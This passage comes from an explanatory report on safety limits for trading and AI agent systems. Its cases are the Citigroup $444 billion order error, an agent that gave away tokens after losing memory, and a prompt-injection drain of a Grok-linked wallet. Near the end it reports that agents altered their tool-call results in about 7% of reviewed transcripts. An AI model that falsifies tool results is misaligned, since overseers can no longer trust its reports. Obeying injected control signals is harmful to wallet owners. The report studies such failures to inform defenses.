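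Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the faulty computer sends 50, so the three values are 50, 2 and 2. The middle value is still 2, but the average of the first two is 26, far above the angle at which an aircraft stalls. Using the middle value throughout would have excluded this error. The rule for combining the values sometimes used the average instead, so the additional sensors did not help.

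In the payment examples, the software only refuses an action, so a needless restriction causes only delays or lost business. The A330's protection moved the controls, and when it did so needlessly, the movement threw people against the ceiling. If software tightens a limit by taking an action of its own, that action needs a limit too. A smaller maximum control movement in cruise would have reduced the injuries, but it might also have weakened the protection in a real stall.

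The same distinction applies to trading software that reacts to a false loss reading. Blocking new orders leaves the owner's position unchanged, while selling the position is a new trade that can lose money.

### A trading error that passed several limits

On 2 May 2022, a human trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the FCA and the PRA, fined the bank a total of almost £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through Citigroup's systems. An AI agent's order could pass through the same checks.

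| Stage | Orders for individual shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | | $58 million |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
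| Sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit cost $7,684. The screen should have shown the total value, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58 million. This differed from the number the trader expected only by the minus sign. Another check, for baskets worth more than $100 million, could not calculate the value either and produced only a warning that market data was missing. A fallback limit of zero, which Coinbase applies when it cannot value a capped order, would have stopped the sale at this point.

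The software then listed 711 warnings in one window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, and the software did not require the trader to read them first. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The limits that nobody at the desk could override applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. Under the $2 billion limit alone, 349 orders could total almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had applied a limit to whole baskets since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. The New York limit was $4 billion in 2022, and the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

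The FCA concluded that a context-dependent limit Citigroup used elsewhere would also have stopped the entire basket. On orders that took another route to the market, the bank blocked any that exceeded 95% of the share's average daily trading volume. The London desk had only a warning at 30%, which the trader overrode along with the other warnings. Whether the trader could override the limit therefore mattered more than whether it was fixed or context-dependent.

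Citigroup added both limits within two weeks. But the $4 billion basket limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order ten times too large, at $580 million, could still pass it. That order might also pass the volume limit if it consisted of heavily traded shares. A much lower basket limit would catch it but would also stop many genuine trades. The bank could let a second person approve orders between that lower limit and $4 billion, since the person who made a mistake may easily miss it.

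### Limits that people loosened or worked around

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, staff raised this percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error 26 months later. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that at 5% it would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. A temporary increase should have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the increase.

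The PRA found that traders in another part of the equities business changed a maximum order value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. A nominally fixed limit that changes about 70 times a month works more like one that the trader chooses.

An earlier incident shows how a fixed limit can cause a loss when staff resubmit only one side of a blocked trade. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which would have left it with no net position. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

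The exchange's limit worked as intended on each order, but the two orders were safe only together. An AI agent that buys one asset and sells another to offset the risk can have the same problem. Its checking software should accept or refuse such a pair as a unit, and repeat that check if someone resubmits part of it.

Human monitoring added little protection in the 2022 error. The team that normally watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the error about 11 minutes after sending the order, because the desk's risk position looked wrong, and took another three minutes to cancel it.

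The trading program did limit the damage, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. It spread the orders over the rest of the day, so after 14 minutes less than 1% of the $189 billion it received had traded. A rate limit can therefore contain an error that has passed every size check, as long as someone notices in time.

### An agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde received a request on social media for about $320 and sent tokens worth roughly $450,000. Its developer, Nik Pash, had given it access to trading software and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. His post about the incident, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, mentions no cap on transfers.

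The wallet's balance was therefore the only limit on a loss, and strangers could increase that balance. They had created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and gave them to people who asked for money.

According to Pash, the error happened in these steps:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded 200 characters.
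2. Pash started a new session, and the agent read its old conversations to catch up. It recovered the habit of giving away tokens but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them.
3. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for the next person who asked.
4. It checked its balance only after the purchase, took the whole balance for what it had just bought, and sent everything.

ForkLog (2026) reports another explanation, from a user who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about $320, but misread the raw number from the software and sent 52.439 million. If so, the software should convert token amounts into a unit that the agent cannot misread. If Pash is right, the agent should instead check its balance before and after each purchase, or read the amount from the purchase record.

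A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment in either case, but still allowed the usual gifts and the $500 rewards that the agent later paid people for small tasks. Even a cap of $5,000 would have reduced the possible loss by 99%. The cap has to be in dollars, because a limit on the number of tokens allows larger payments as their price rises. The price used to convert tokens to dollars also has to be one that outsiders cannot easily push down, since a falsely low price would let more tokens through.

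Repeated gifts could still have emptied the wallet, so the agent also needed a daily limit. Better memory would not have replaced either limit, because an enforced limit still applies when the agent loses the information behind it. The software that was supposed to save important facts ran only when a conversation became too long, and this one ended in a crash.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, but anyone who tried to sell 5% of a new token's supply at once would probably have received much less. Pash also reports that the publicity increased trading in the token, which earned fees for the agent, and that the agent's wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

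### A permission signal that an outsider could change

In the Bankr case of May 2026, an outsider could change the signal that set the permissions of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the tokens taken at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money came back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and the rest remained in dispute.

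The owner has to replace such a signal with one that only the owner can change. Measuring the original signal more accurately would not help, because the software can read it correctly and still give an outsider too much power.

A fixed cap on the daily total would have limited the loss even with the unsafe signal, as long as the signal could not also change the cap.

### What selected failures cannot show

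A fixed cap would probably have reduced the harm in five of the six main cases, and in the Uber crash fixed limits were part of the problem. But these cases illustrate different kinds of failure and are not a random sample, so the count does not show which kind of limit is safer.

Incident reports rarely include the number of agents working under each kind of limit. Suppose 1,000 companies use fixed limits and ten of them report a serious loss, while 100 use context-dependent limits and three report one. Most of the reports then come from companies with fixed limits, although companies with context-dependent limits report losses at three times the rate.

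Even when the number of trips or flights is known, the accident rate may be very uncertain. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 trips is consistent with a true rate from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. The estimate is also biased upwards, because the route attracted attention only after someone had died there. The fault behind the Qantas accident was even rarer. Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

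Prevented accidents usually leave no public record. The public knows that Citigroup's limits stopped $255 billion of mistaken orders only because the rest got through. If the $4 billion limit had applied to the London desk, the software would have cancelled the basket, the trader would have re-entered it correctly, and the regulators would have had no reason to publish anything.

The cost of limits goes unreported for a similar reason. In the earlier invoice example, the strict limit cost $1.90 per large invoice, or $190,000 over 100,000 invoices. That is about as much as the Bankr wallet lost, but nobody files an incident report when an employee spends two minutes checking an invoice. Comparisons based on accident reports are therefore biased toward strict limits.

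Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the risks of letting Uber's software brake harder. False alarms would then have caused more sudden stops, and other drivers might have run into the cars. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, though some of these may have had nothing to do with braking. To choose the best limit, Uber would have needed to know how often its software braked unnecessarily, how often such braking injured someone, and how many collisions the software's braking prevented.

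The quality of the evidence varies as well. Crash investigators can examine data recorders and interview witnesses, and regulators can require a bank to hand over its records. For Lobstar Wilde, the main source is the developer, whose explanation depends partly on reconstructing what the agent knew. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that people harmed by an agent may have to get the evidence from the company they are making a claim against. They also cite an investigation in which agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, which makes an agent's own account weak evidence of what happened.

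Hua and colleagues built a system that records an agent's actions so that later changes to the record can be detected, and checks the record against fixed rules. On three benchmarks, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agent's software also recorded the user's permissions and other security information as structured data. Any statistics based on these checks would omit the violations that the system missed.

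False alarms, by contrast, inflate such statistics. The original version had a false-positive rate of 6.7%. If 50 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, the system correctly flags about 32 of them and wrongly flags about 64 of the other 950. Counting the flags would therefore give about 96 violations, almost twice the true number.

A company can collect some of the missing evidence itself by recording every action that a limit blocks and having people review a random sample. Reviewing 300 blocked actions lets it estimate the share that were blocked needlessly to within about six percentage points. It also has to review allowed actions to identify any that the limit should have blocked. These mistakes are harder to find. If one in 1,000 allowed payments is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, so the company should check the largest payments more often than the rest.
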